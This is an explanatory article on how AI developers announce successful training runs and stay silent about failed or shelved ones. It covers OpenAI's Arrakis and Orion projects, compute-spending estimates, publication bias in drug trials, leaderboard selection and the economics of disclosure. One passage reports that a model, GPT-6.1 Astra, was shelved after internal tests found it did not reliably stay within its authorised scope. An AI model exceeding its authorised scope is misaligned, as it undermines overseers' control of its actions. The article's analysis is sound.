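# Selective announcement of AI successes and silence about failed training runs

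## Which training runs the public hears about

Companies that develop large AI models announce the ones that work. They seldom report the training runs they gave up or the finished models that disappointed them, so anyone who judges the pace of AI from announcements alone sees a filtered sample. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4, which made news around the world. That spring it began to train Arrakis, a model meant to match GPT-4 at a lower running cost, but it had dropped the project by the middle of the year. OpenAI had never announced Arrakis, and the public learned of it that October from *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*, an article by Victor and Holmes in the technology publication The Information.

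Arrakis was a sparse model, meaning it used only part of its neural network on any given input, which lowers the cost of computing each answer. OpenAI also had another motive. It was finishing negotiations with Microsoft over a $10 billion deal, and a success would have helped it show how fast it could produce one large model after another. According to The Decoder, which summarised the same article, the team soon saw that performance was too low and spent a month on changes before OpenAI's leadership ended the project. The sparse design had worked in early tests, and it was unclear why it failed in the larger model. The outcome disappointed some executives at Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) also relayed. Three outlets carried the story, but the account of what went wrong in training comes from two unnamed people.

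### From first experiment to release

A training run is one continuous job in which computers use data to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). It can last hours on a few chips or months on tens of thousands. Developers begin with experimental runs, which test a design or prepare for a larger run and are not intended for release. Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of data. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable product.

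Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured this whole sequence for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Between pretraining and post-training, the developers added a stage on curated data and another that extended the length of text the model could handle. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning came last. The model made many long attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training strengthened whatever had led to the right ones. For the larger model, pretraining took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), and the post-training specific to its reasoning version took about 97,000. In a project of this shape, a developer has used most of the computing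 time for the final version by the end of pretraining, but reinforcement learning can still change how good the model is.

A project can stop anywhere along this path. Nobody outside notices when one stops in the experimental stage, and they have little reason to. A developer can also hold back a large run before it starts. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a new base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Arrakis got further, but its design, which had passed small tests, underperformed at scale, where problems are expensive to discover. Even after post-training and testing, a developer can decide not to release a model.

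### Five outcomes that outsiders confuse

An abandoned run is one the developer stops before completion and never resumes. Arrakis was probably one, though Victor and Holmes wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the "launch", and a developer can also scrap the launch of a model that has finished training.

A developer shelves a model when it cancels the release or postpones it indefinitely after training has finished or is far advanced. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Scraps Release Of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A shelved model is not necessarily weak, and Astra's training had gone well enough to produce a model that researchers could test and OpenAI had planned to sell.

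Some models do come out, but late or under a lesser name than people expected, as with the model OpenAI called Orion internally and released as GPT-4.5. Outsiders can test such a model like any other, but they can't see what target it missed, if any.

Developers also keep some models for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that employees worried the two companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release. Silence about such a model hides a success, so the public frontier, meaning the best measured performance of any publicly known model, understates what the companies have in house.

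The last outcome is an experiment that nobody meant to release. Such experiments are by far the most numerous, and many fail. Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, logged 3,534 training runs for the newer parts of Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the logs in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* and classed 1,472 of the runs as failed because of bugs, bad settings or architectures that didn't work. Only four of the failed runs used more than a year of a single chip's time. Kyutai still released Moshi. If a headline had accurately reported that the developer "abandoned four runs in ten", readers would have learned almost nothing about whether the project was in trouble.

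All five can look the same to outsiders, who hear a rumoured codename and then see either no product or a smaller one than the rumour suggested. But they support quite different inferences. An abandoned run may be evidence that a method has stopped producing gains, whereas a model kept inside the company may be evidence that the method worked too well.

### Who controls the disclosure

The public usually learns about a training run from the company that ran it, and the company decides whether to announce it, when, and how much to tell. Companies leave out a lot even when they announce successes. OpenAI's 98-page paper on GPT-4 disclosed nothing about the contents of the training data, as a critic at the software company Nomic AI pointed out that week. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition. Competition would also be a reason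 to keep failures quiet, since a rival who learns that an approach doesn't work saves the cost of trying it. Silence about a failed run therefore isn't by itself a sign of embarrassment.

Insiders and the journalists they talk to control leaks, so the company can't choose the timing. But readers can't check the account, and the insiders may know only part of the project. Leaks are probably also skewed towards dramatic stories, since people have little reason to call a reporter about a run that failed for dull technical reasons.

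Investor filings are different because the law penalizes false statements in them, though the company still writes the text. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, carries the standard notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not ruled on its accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff do comment on confidential drafts, and companies often revise in response. But National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* found that a table of contractual obligations stayed blank through the first draft, five confidential amendments and the first public version. Filings also exist to inform investors, so they may leave out a failed run that never threatened revenue.

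Legislators decide which training runs a developer must report to regulators and what the report must include. The developer compiles the report, and whether the public sees it depends on the statute and the agency.

Outside reviewers depend on the company for access. López-Rauhut and colleagues could count Kyutai's failed runs because Kyutai had kept detailed logs and chose to share them. They still had to leave out extra machines that Kyutai rented for three months, because they lacked the data. Anthropic has agreed to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as confirming that it will do so even if its rivals do not. How much the public learns from these evaluators will depend on both what they see and what they may publish.

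### The size of the unseen part

The best estimates of how much computing doesn't go into released models come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6%, roughly $500 million, went to final training runs, which produced the versions it released. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimated shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

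The OpenAI figure comes from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later described. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute, and added this to the training compute because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. If the period were three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final run's share about 8%. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

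Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the total. Epoch estimated that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges put the cost of the run between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely because all three estimates would have to be off in the same direction. But even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the $5 billion in spending, so the finding that final runs took a minority of it holds even if the exact percentage is wrong.

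MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their research compute spending, $141 million and $216 million over twelve months. Denain and Wu matched that spending to models released about a quarter later and converted each model's training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

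They assumed that pretraining runs achieve 15 to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed, a fraction called utilisation. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the chips they assumed, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $22 million. To get a range, they drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs. For reinforcement learning, they give utilisation as 5 to 20% in the body of the article but 1 to 10% in its appendix, and the discrepancy matters for any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

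MiniMax's higher share depends on a guess about its video model Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. The middle estimate is about 40% of the company's total for final training runs. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers and omits its own hardware. The differences between the three companies' shares therefore mean very little.

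Two projects with measured chip time, from developers who opened their records, give similar or lower shares.

| Developer | Total counted | Share in final runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |
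| Kyutai, Moshi | about 3 million GPU-hours | under 4% | López-Rauhut and colleagues |

Dollars and chip-hours don't directly measure operations (FLOP), since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Morrison and colleagues infer that the gap would be even wider in FLOP, which seems backwards. If a dollar of experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training, final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Denain and Wu's own caveat is in the same direction.

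Older estimates of total development compute were lower relative to the final run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put the total at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2, which would make the final run nearly half of the total. Morrison and colleagues also found that the final run was about half for the earlier Olmo models. They attribute the increase since then to extra stages of post-training, each of which needs its own experiments.

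The other 90% of OpenAI's spending covers more than failed runs. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models that are never released, but they don't say how much each takes. Among these projects, only Kyutai's logs show in detail what such a remainder contains. Design and tuning took 71% of the project's compute, ablations (tests that remove one component to see what it contributes) and safety analyses 11%, and debugging and failed runs together almost 14%. The last figure somewhat understates the unsuccessful work, since the 71% includes directions that Kyutai explored and later discarded. López-Rauhut and colleagues also warn against generalising from one unusually novel project at a new laboratory.

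If, for illustration, the 14% held for OpenAI in 2024, it would come to $700 million, more than all the final runs together. The spending data don't show whether such a sum went on thousands of small mishaps or on one large failure like Arrakis. The capacity for large unannounced runs has also grown. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and about half of the 2025 compute went to research and development. By the end of that year the company had the equivalent of some 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a laboratory with one million could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time. A developer of that size could abandon one of those runs after tying up only a few per cent of its capacity while the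 run lasted.

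## How silence about failures distorts estimates of progress

Researchers in other fields met this problem long before anyone trained a language model. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, pointed out that nobody can tell how many studies in a given area researchers have carried out but never reported. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. In the extreme case Rosenthal described, none of the effects a field studies are real, but about 5% of its studies pass this test by luck. Journals publish those, the other 95% stay in file drawers, and the literature fills with effects that don't exist.

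Rosenthal couldn't open the drawers, so he worked out how full they would have to be to overturn a published finding. The calculation starts from each study's z score, the distance of its result from zero in standard errors. To combine several studies, one adds their z scores and divides by the square root of the number of studies. Hidden studies that average zero leave the sum alone but increase the number, so they pull the combined score down. It reaches the usual threshold of 1.645 (whose square is 2.706) when

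hidden studies = (sum of published z scores)² ÷ 2.706 − number of published studies

The combined result of ten published studies with an average z of 1.5 would stay statistically significant even if about 73 hidden null results were included. This calculation assumes that the hidden studies average zero, which favors the published finding, since some of them may have found the opposite effect.

### What a complete list of trials revealed

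Measuring selective publication directly requires a list of all the studies, including the unpublished ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for drugs sold in the United States, because companies must register every trial they intend to use to support an application, specify in advance how they will analyse it, and later submit the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with what had appeared in journals.

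The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, presented them as positive, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published article would therefore have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, compared with 38 out of 74, or 51%, in the FDA's records.

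The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%, and for individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11 to 69%. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached a journal had an average effect of 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished ones accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference. The rest comes from how the articles presented the trials they covered. In the 11 misreported trials, the main outcome named in the protocol had shown no significant effect, and the articles emphasised a different, favourable result. Nine of the articles left out the main outcome.

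AI developers can likewise say nothing about a run, or release the model and choose the benchmarks on which it does well. But the antidepressant trials are far from Rosenthal's extreme case, because the drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues included all the trials. Selective reporting had exaggerated a real effect, and the same could well be true of progress in AI.

More openness seems to have reduced the exaggeration. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, after journals and US law had tightened the rules on registering trials and reporting results. Articles agreed with the FDA on 47% of the negative trials, up from 11%, and the inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. These figures are rough because the newer group had only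 15 negative trials.

Some evidence suggests that machine learning researchers have the same habit. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to have beaten conventional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline. The same paper cites a comparison from psychology, in which 96% of 152 standard articles reported a positive result, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome. Some of this very large gap may arise because researchers save their riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports.

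Outsiders have no comparable list of AI training runs, so nobody can calculate how inflated estimates of AI progress are in the way Turner's team did for antidepressants. But outsiders can still work out which estimates the missing runs would bias.

### Ten runs in five years

Suppose a developer carries out ten six-month training runs, one after another. Six succeed, and each success adds 10 points to the developer's best score on some index. The developer releases those six models. The other four runs add nothing, and the developer never mentions them. After five years the public frontier has risen by 60 points, or 12 a year.

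A forecaster who plots the best public score against the date and extends the line will predict 12 points a year. Her prediction is correct even though she has never heard of the four failures, because each failure took six months in which the best score did not rise, and her graph includes those months.

Another forecaster sees that each new model is 10 points better than the last and learns that a training run takes six months. He predicts a gain of 20 points a year, which is two-thirds too high. Both of his inputs are true, but he multiplied the gain per released model by the number of all runs, including those that didn't lead to a release. If he had used the number of releases, 1.2 a year, he would also have got 12 points.

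| Estimate | From the six released models | From all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per run | 10 points | 6 points |
| Gain per unit of compute (one run = one unit) | 10 points | 6 points |
| Share of runs that succeed | 100% | 60% |
| Gain per year | 12 points | 12 points |

Silence about failures inflates estimates of what a run achieves, how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and how likely the next run is to work. The estimate of capability per unit of compute probably matters most for AI, because many arguments about the future start from a planned increase in computing power and estimate how much capability it will bring. If that estimate is based on released models and the compute in their final training runs, it leaves out the compute the developer used on failed runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research and development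 compute in 2024, so the omission could be large, though most of the remaining compute needn't have gone to failures.

The graph by date is much safer, but it is slow to show a change in the failure rate. Suppose that the chance of success in each run drops from 60% to 30%, which halves the true pace to 6 points a year. The forecaster can detect the drop only from a lack of releases. A full year without one would happen 16% of the time at the old success rate and 49% of the time at the new one, so it is evidence of a drop but not proof. In practice, she would also have to consider that the developer might have started a longer run or might still be testing a finished model.

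Failures show up as lost time only if a developer does its runs one after another. A developer with enough chips can do several at once, so a failed run costs money but leaves no gap on the graph if another succeeds. If the chance of success fell to 30% and the developer did three simultaneous runs instead of one, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time. If each half-year with any success added 10 points, the frontier would rise by about 13 points a year, slightly faster than before, while the computing bill tripled. A forecaster who looked only at dates would see a healthy trend until the developer could no longer pay for the extra runs. A smooth public record is therefore weaker evidence of how well a company's methods are working when the company can afford more parallel runs.

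Hidden successes bias the graph in the opposite direction. Suppose the developer keeps each successful model to itself for six months before release. At 12 points a year, the public frontier will stay about 6 points below the private one, but the two lines will have the same slope. If the delay instead grows steadily from nothing to a full year over the five years, the public will see at the end only what the company had a year earlier, which is 48 points of progress out of 60. The forecaster would then calculate 9.6 points a year, which is a fifth too low. Her colleague could be overestimating the gain per run at the same time, because a company can hide both its failures and its best model.

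### Selecting the best of several tries

The example treats each run as a success or failure. More often, developers have several usable versions of a model and publish the one that scores highest. A version's score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, such as which questions the test included, so the highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as quality.

If scores vary independently around the same average in a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best score is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above the average for two tries, 1.54 for ten, and about 2.0 for 27. Going from two tries to ten therefore adds about one standard deviation, while the next 17 tries add less than half of one.

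Decision analysts call this result the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's example, a decision-maker estimates the value of three options, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. If the three are equally good, the chosen one will on average turn out 0.85 worse than its estimate. The gap shrinks when the options differ, because a much better option gets chosen even when its estimate isn't too high. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the gap at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The original article had understated these figures as 0.22 and 0.00.

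It therefore matters a great deal whether the versions differ in quality or only in luck. Suppose that true quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points and measurement error adds a standard deviation of 4. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of 5 (9 + 16 = 25). The best of 27 versions will score about 10 points above the average, and the expected split is

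real advantage = 10 × 9 ÷ 25 = 3.6 points

luck = 10 × 16 ÷ 25 = 6.4 points

If someone tested the winner again on fresh questions, its lead over the average version would fall, on average, from 10 points to 3.6. The 6.4 points lost don't reflect real ability, so a published score that includes them overstates the public frontier. Users of the released model do get the remaining 3.6 points, so the frontier is that much higher. Those points mislead only people who assume the winner is typical of what the developer's methods produce.

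Selection of this kind doesn't necessarily affect a trend. If every release over five years is the best of ten versions, and scores vary by 5 points, each published result is about 7.7 points above the average version, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. But if the developer chooses from two versions in the first year and 27 in the last, the gap grows from 2.8 points to 10, adding 1.4 points a year to the apparent rate of progress. With the mixture of quality and luck above, nearly two-thirds of that addition would be spurious, and the rest would be real progress from making more versions. The spurious part is small against an underlying trend of 12 points a year, but it matters much more to someone comparing two models released in the same month.

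Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that it let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions before one release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking. The researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but want the ranking's operators to publish every score and limit the number of versions tested.

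The figure of 2.0 standard deviations for 27 tries assumes that the tries are independent. It is too high for versions of one model, which share most of their training and tend to get the same questions wrong. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum is halved, and 27 versions give about the same advantage as three or four independent ones.

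Outsiders don't know how many versions of a model a developer tried or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore take an approach similar to Rosenthal's. For each assumed level of correlation between versions, they calculate how many hidden versions the developer could have tried before a model's published lead over a rival stopped being statistically convincing. With 27 versions, the lead needed to be convincing was the same as for 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on the assumed correlation.

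The correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family of five related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests. But the ranking they were studying gives each test equal weight in its average, and scores on a short test vary more at random than scores on a long one. A mathematics test with 1,319 questions therefore contributed 91% of the variance in the average, and a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions only 9%. The models' results were much less correlated on the mathematics test, and the correlation of their average scores was 0.46. By the square-root rule, an outsider who used 0.90 would underestimate the benefit of selection by more than half. Under a different assumption about which parts of the tests count as random, the correlation of the average scores rose to 0.92, so using 0.90 would overestimate the benefit.

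Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. Hidden selection could have changed the conclusion in only the other three. For models ranked next to each other, ordinary measurement error is usually a larger problem than hidden selection, and readers who ignore small differences will avoid most of the harm from both.

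### When silence ought to count as bad news

So far the outsiders have taken published results at face value. Economists have argued that they shouldn't need to, because a sensible audience can learn from what a company leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed how such inferences could force companies to disclose nearly everything.

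In a simple hypothetical case, many developers each have one finished model, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer can prove its model's quality at no cost or stay silent. If nobody discloses, outsiders assume the average, 50, so every developer with a model above 50 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the undisclosed models average 25, so developers with models between 25 and 50 disclose too, and the average of the rest falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst model is left, so outsiders can safely take silence to mean that a model has the lowest possible quality.

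This works only if the developer wants to look as good as possible, disclosure is free and believable, and outsiders know there is a result to disclose. None of these conditions holds reliably in AI.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) analyses what happens when disclosure harms the discloser, for instance by giving information to competitors. Suppose that in the example above the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points. A developer now discloses only if its model's quality minus 10 is better than the average of the undisclosed models. If every developer below some threshold stays silent, that average is half the threshold, so the threshold is 20. With a loss of 30 points the threshold is 60, and more than half of the developers stay silent, including some whose models are better than average. With a loss of 50 or more, nobody discloses. Outsiders can therefore conclude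 less from a developer's silence when disclosure would give more away.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers an audience that doesn't know whether a company has any news. Suppose that half of developers have no finished model and can't prove it. Outsiders who hear nothing can't tell these developers from those with poor models, so a developer with a poor model can benefit from staying silent. With the same even spread of quality, developers with models below about 41 stay silent. Even if only one developer in ten has nothing to report, those with models below about 24 do so. Dye's argument seems to fit large training runs particularly well, since outsiders often don't know whether a run has finished or even started.

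Both models still assume that a developer wants outsiders to think highly of its technology. That is usually true, but a company may want to appear less advanced than it is, perhaps to keep a strong AI system for its own researchers or to avoid alarming regulators before it has finished testing. If so, it might stay silent about its best results as well as its worst.

People may not treat silence as informative even when it is. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. The senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld. The senders expected this. Their beliefs about how receivers would react were right on average, and how much they withheld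 depended strongly on those beliefs. The receivers' mistakes persisted "in the absence of repeated feedback", which is worrying for AI because an outsider who gives a silent company too much credit may never learn what happened. However, a simple laboratory game is a poor guide to how professional investors or forecasters behave, since they have more at stake and more time to think.

A column on VoxEU, where economists write for a general audience, recommends helping customers interpret silence. For AI, that would require knowing why developers stay silent.

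### Motives that reveal something and motives that don't

A developer's motive for staying silent about a training run makes the silence evidence of failure only if the motive is stronger after failure than after success. Embarrassment is stronger after failure, but several other motives are not.

Companies have reason to say little about any training run, because describing a failure or a success can reveal the model's design, its data and the amount of computing power used. If a company kept quiet only to protect its methods, it would be equally quiet about both, and outsiders could infer nothing from its silence. In practice, a successful model usually becomes a product, which the company has to announce even if it keeps its methods secret.

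A company raising money has much to gain from showing investors a strong new model and much to lose from describing a failed one, so having nothing to show when it most needs a success is a bad sign. OpenAI was in this position with Arrakis, a model that would have helped it negotiate with Microsoft. But investors may learn a good deal in confidence while the company stays silent in public.

Recruitment probably has a similar but weaker effect. Researchers like to join a company that appears to be winning, which gives companies a reason to advertise successes and hide failures. But researchers also like to publish, and a company that never lets them write about negative results may be less attractive to some of the people it wants to hire. Rumours also travel between laboratories, so a well-connected applicant may still hear about failures the company hasn't made public.

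Developers have a reason to hide successes as well as failures, since rivals could learn from a success where to invest. A developer with a comfortable lead may prefer its competitors to think it has stalled. Another may announce a success early to discourage competitors or win customers. The more common choice will vary by company and from year to year, so silence that meant failure in one period could have a different cause in the next.

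Failures can also go unreported without anyone deciding to conceal them. Writing up a failed run takes the time of people who have moved on to the next one, while a product launch has a marketing department to publicize it. This makes silence much more likely after a failure.

### How far silence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a number. Suppose that an outsider knows a large run has ended and, from general experience, gives it a 30% chance of having failed. She thinks that a developer would be silent 95% of the time after a failure and 40% of the time after a success, because it might still be testing a good model or have decided to keep it. After a period of silence, the probability of failure is

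(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.285 ÷ 0.565 ≈ 50%

The silence raises her estimate from 30% to about 50%. If she thinks the developer would be silent after 80% of its successes, the second term in the denominator doubles and the result is only about 34%. At 95%, her estimate stays at 30%. None of these inputs is a measurement, but the calculation shows why one person might take a missing announcement as proof of failure while another sees little significance in it. They may agree about how good the developer's engineers are but disagree about how often it keeps a good model quiet.

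The estimated probability that an unannounced run failed should also rise with time. In the weeks after a run ends, silence is normal whatever the outcome, since post-training and testing take a while. If only 10% of successful models were still unannounced after a year and a half, the same calculation would put the probability of failure at 80%. That assumes the developer eventually releases nearly everything that works. If it kept a quarter of its successful models for internal use indefinitely, the probability would never rise above about 62%.

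This all assumes that the outsider knows the run took place. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that it did, and the other figures stay the same, then after the silence she should put a 64% probability on no run, 18% on a failed run and 18% on a successful run that the developer hasn't announced. The silence has barely raised her estimate of failure, which was 15% beforehand. A reliable leak that the run had finished would raise it from 18% to 50%, even if the leaker didn't know the result.

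## OpenAI's Orion and the argument over a scaling plateau

OpenAI spent about two years on a successor to GPT-4 that it called Orion. It told the public very little during that time, but employees described disappointing results to reporters, and by the end of 2024 many people had concluded that AI progress as a whole was levelling off. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-4.5, so outsiders can compare the leaks with a product that anyone could test, and check the claim of a plateau against the next year and a half of results.

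### Two years of statements and leaks

By October 2023, OpenAI's executives were already talking about GPT-5. Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had said at a conference that GPT-5 might still invent facts. The public's knowledge of failed training that year came from The Information's article on Arrakis, the cheaper model that OpenAI had dropped by the middle of 2023.

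Fourteen months after that article, the Wall Street Journal described a different role for Arrakis in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024). Griffin (2025), in *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing*, appears to reproduce most of the Journal's text. In the Journal's account, Arrakis was a mid-2023 training run that also tested a new design for Orion. It went slowly, which implied that a full-sized run would take extremely long and be correspondingly expensive.

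Both accounts could be true if OpenAI used a cheap model to test a design it hoped to scale up later. But the dates fit badly, because in one account OpenAI gave up at about the time it started in the other. Both accounts also rely on unnamed sources. Outsiders can be fairly sure that a project called Arrakis disappointed OpenAI in 2023, but much less sure of its purpose.

In a talk at Stanford in 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed "a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be far more capable than GPT-4. According to the Journal's sources, his researchers spent the first months of that year preparing another attempt at Orion. They did a couple of smaller runs to build confidence, and in May they began a large one that they expected to last until November. During that run, they found that the training data was less varied than they had thought. The smaller runs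 hadn't revealed this, probably because they used too little of the data to exhaust its variety. OpenAI had spent too much to start again, so the researchers looked for more varied data and added it during the run. The Journal couldn't establish whether this helped.

Good training text was scarce. OpenAI hired people to write new code and solve mathematics problems, with explanations, but a thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens, the word fragments on which a model trains. GPT-4 had used an estimated 13 trillion tokens, which would take the same group several thousand years to write. OpenAI also tried text generated by its own models, but anonymous employees said that this made Orion too similar to the older ones, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a round-up of that autumn's reports.

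The public still had not heard of any trouble with Orion. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In October, investors valued the company at $157 billion. The Journal attributed that valuation in large part to Altman's prediction that GPT-5 would be a "significant leap forward".

In early November 2024, The Information published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*. According to the summary in TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who had tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck* quotes the phrase "far smaller" and adds that Orion was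 stronger in language but perhaps no better than GPT-4 at coding. Outlets disagreed about how far the training had got. Dataconomy (2024) reported that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training, while the round-up put this at a quarter and treated the training as finished. For OpenAI's part, Altman said that month that the company would release nothing called GPT-5 in 2024.

The Journal reported on 20 December that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for Orion, and that the model fell short of the researchers' hopes each time. It was better than the company's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it. Microsoft had expected to see it around the middle of the year.

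The Journal reported in its opening paragraph, which OODA Loop reprinted, that a six-month training run "can cost around half a billion dollars" in computing. This is a general estimate for a run of that length, drawn from public and private sources, not the amount OpenAI paid for either run. Griffin presented it in his headline as the actual cost of each run and added that the model was "still failing", though he published in May 2025, three months after OpenAI had released Orion.

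### The release as GPT-4.5

On 12 February 2025, Altman confirmed that Orion would become GPT-4.5. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but 'Orion's' capabilities already lag competitors* (Kahn, 2025) reports that it would be the last model OpenAI built by the old method of making pretraining ever larger. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. The company had no fixed criteria for that name, and the Journal had reported that executives would award it largely on gut feeling. OpenAI could therefore choose the name after seeing the model's results and avoid publicly missing a target.

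OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. It called the model its largest but declined to give its size or the computing power it had used, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o, the standard model of the time, cost $2.50 and $10, according to Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), so the new model cost 30 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* notes that the original GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60, and a version for longer texts $60 and $120. The price of GPT-4.5 looked absurd mainly because developers had since grown used to small, efficient models.

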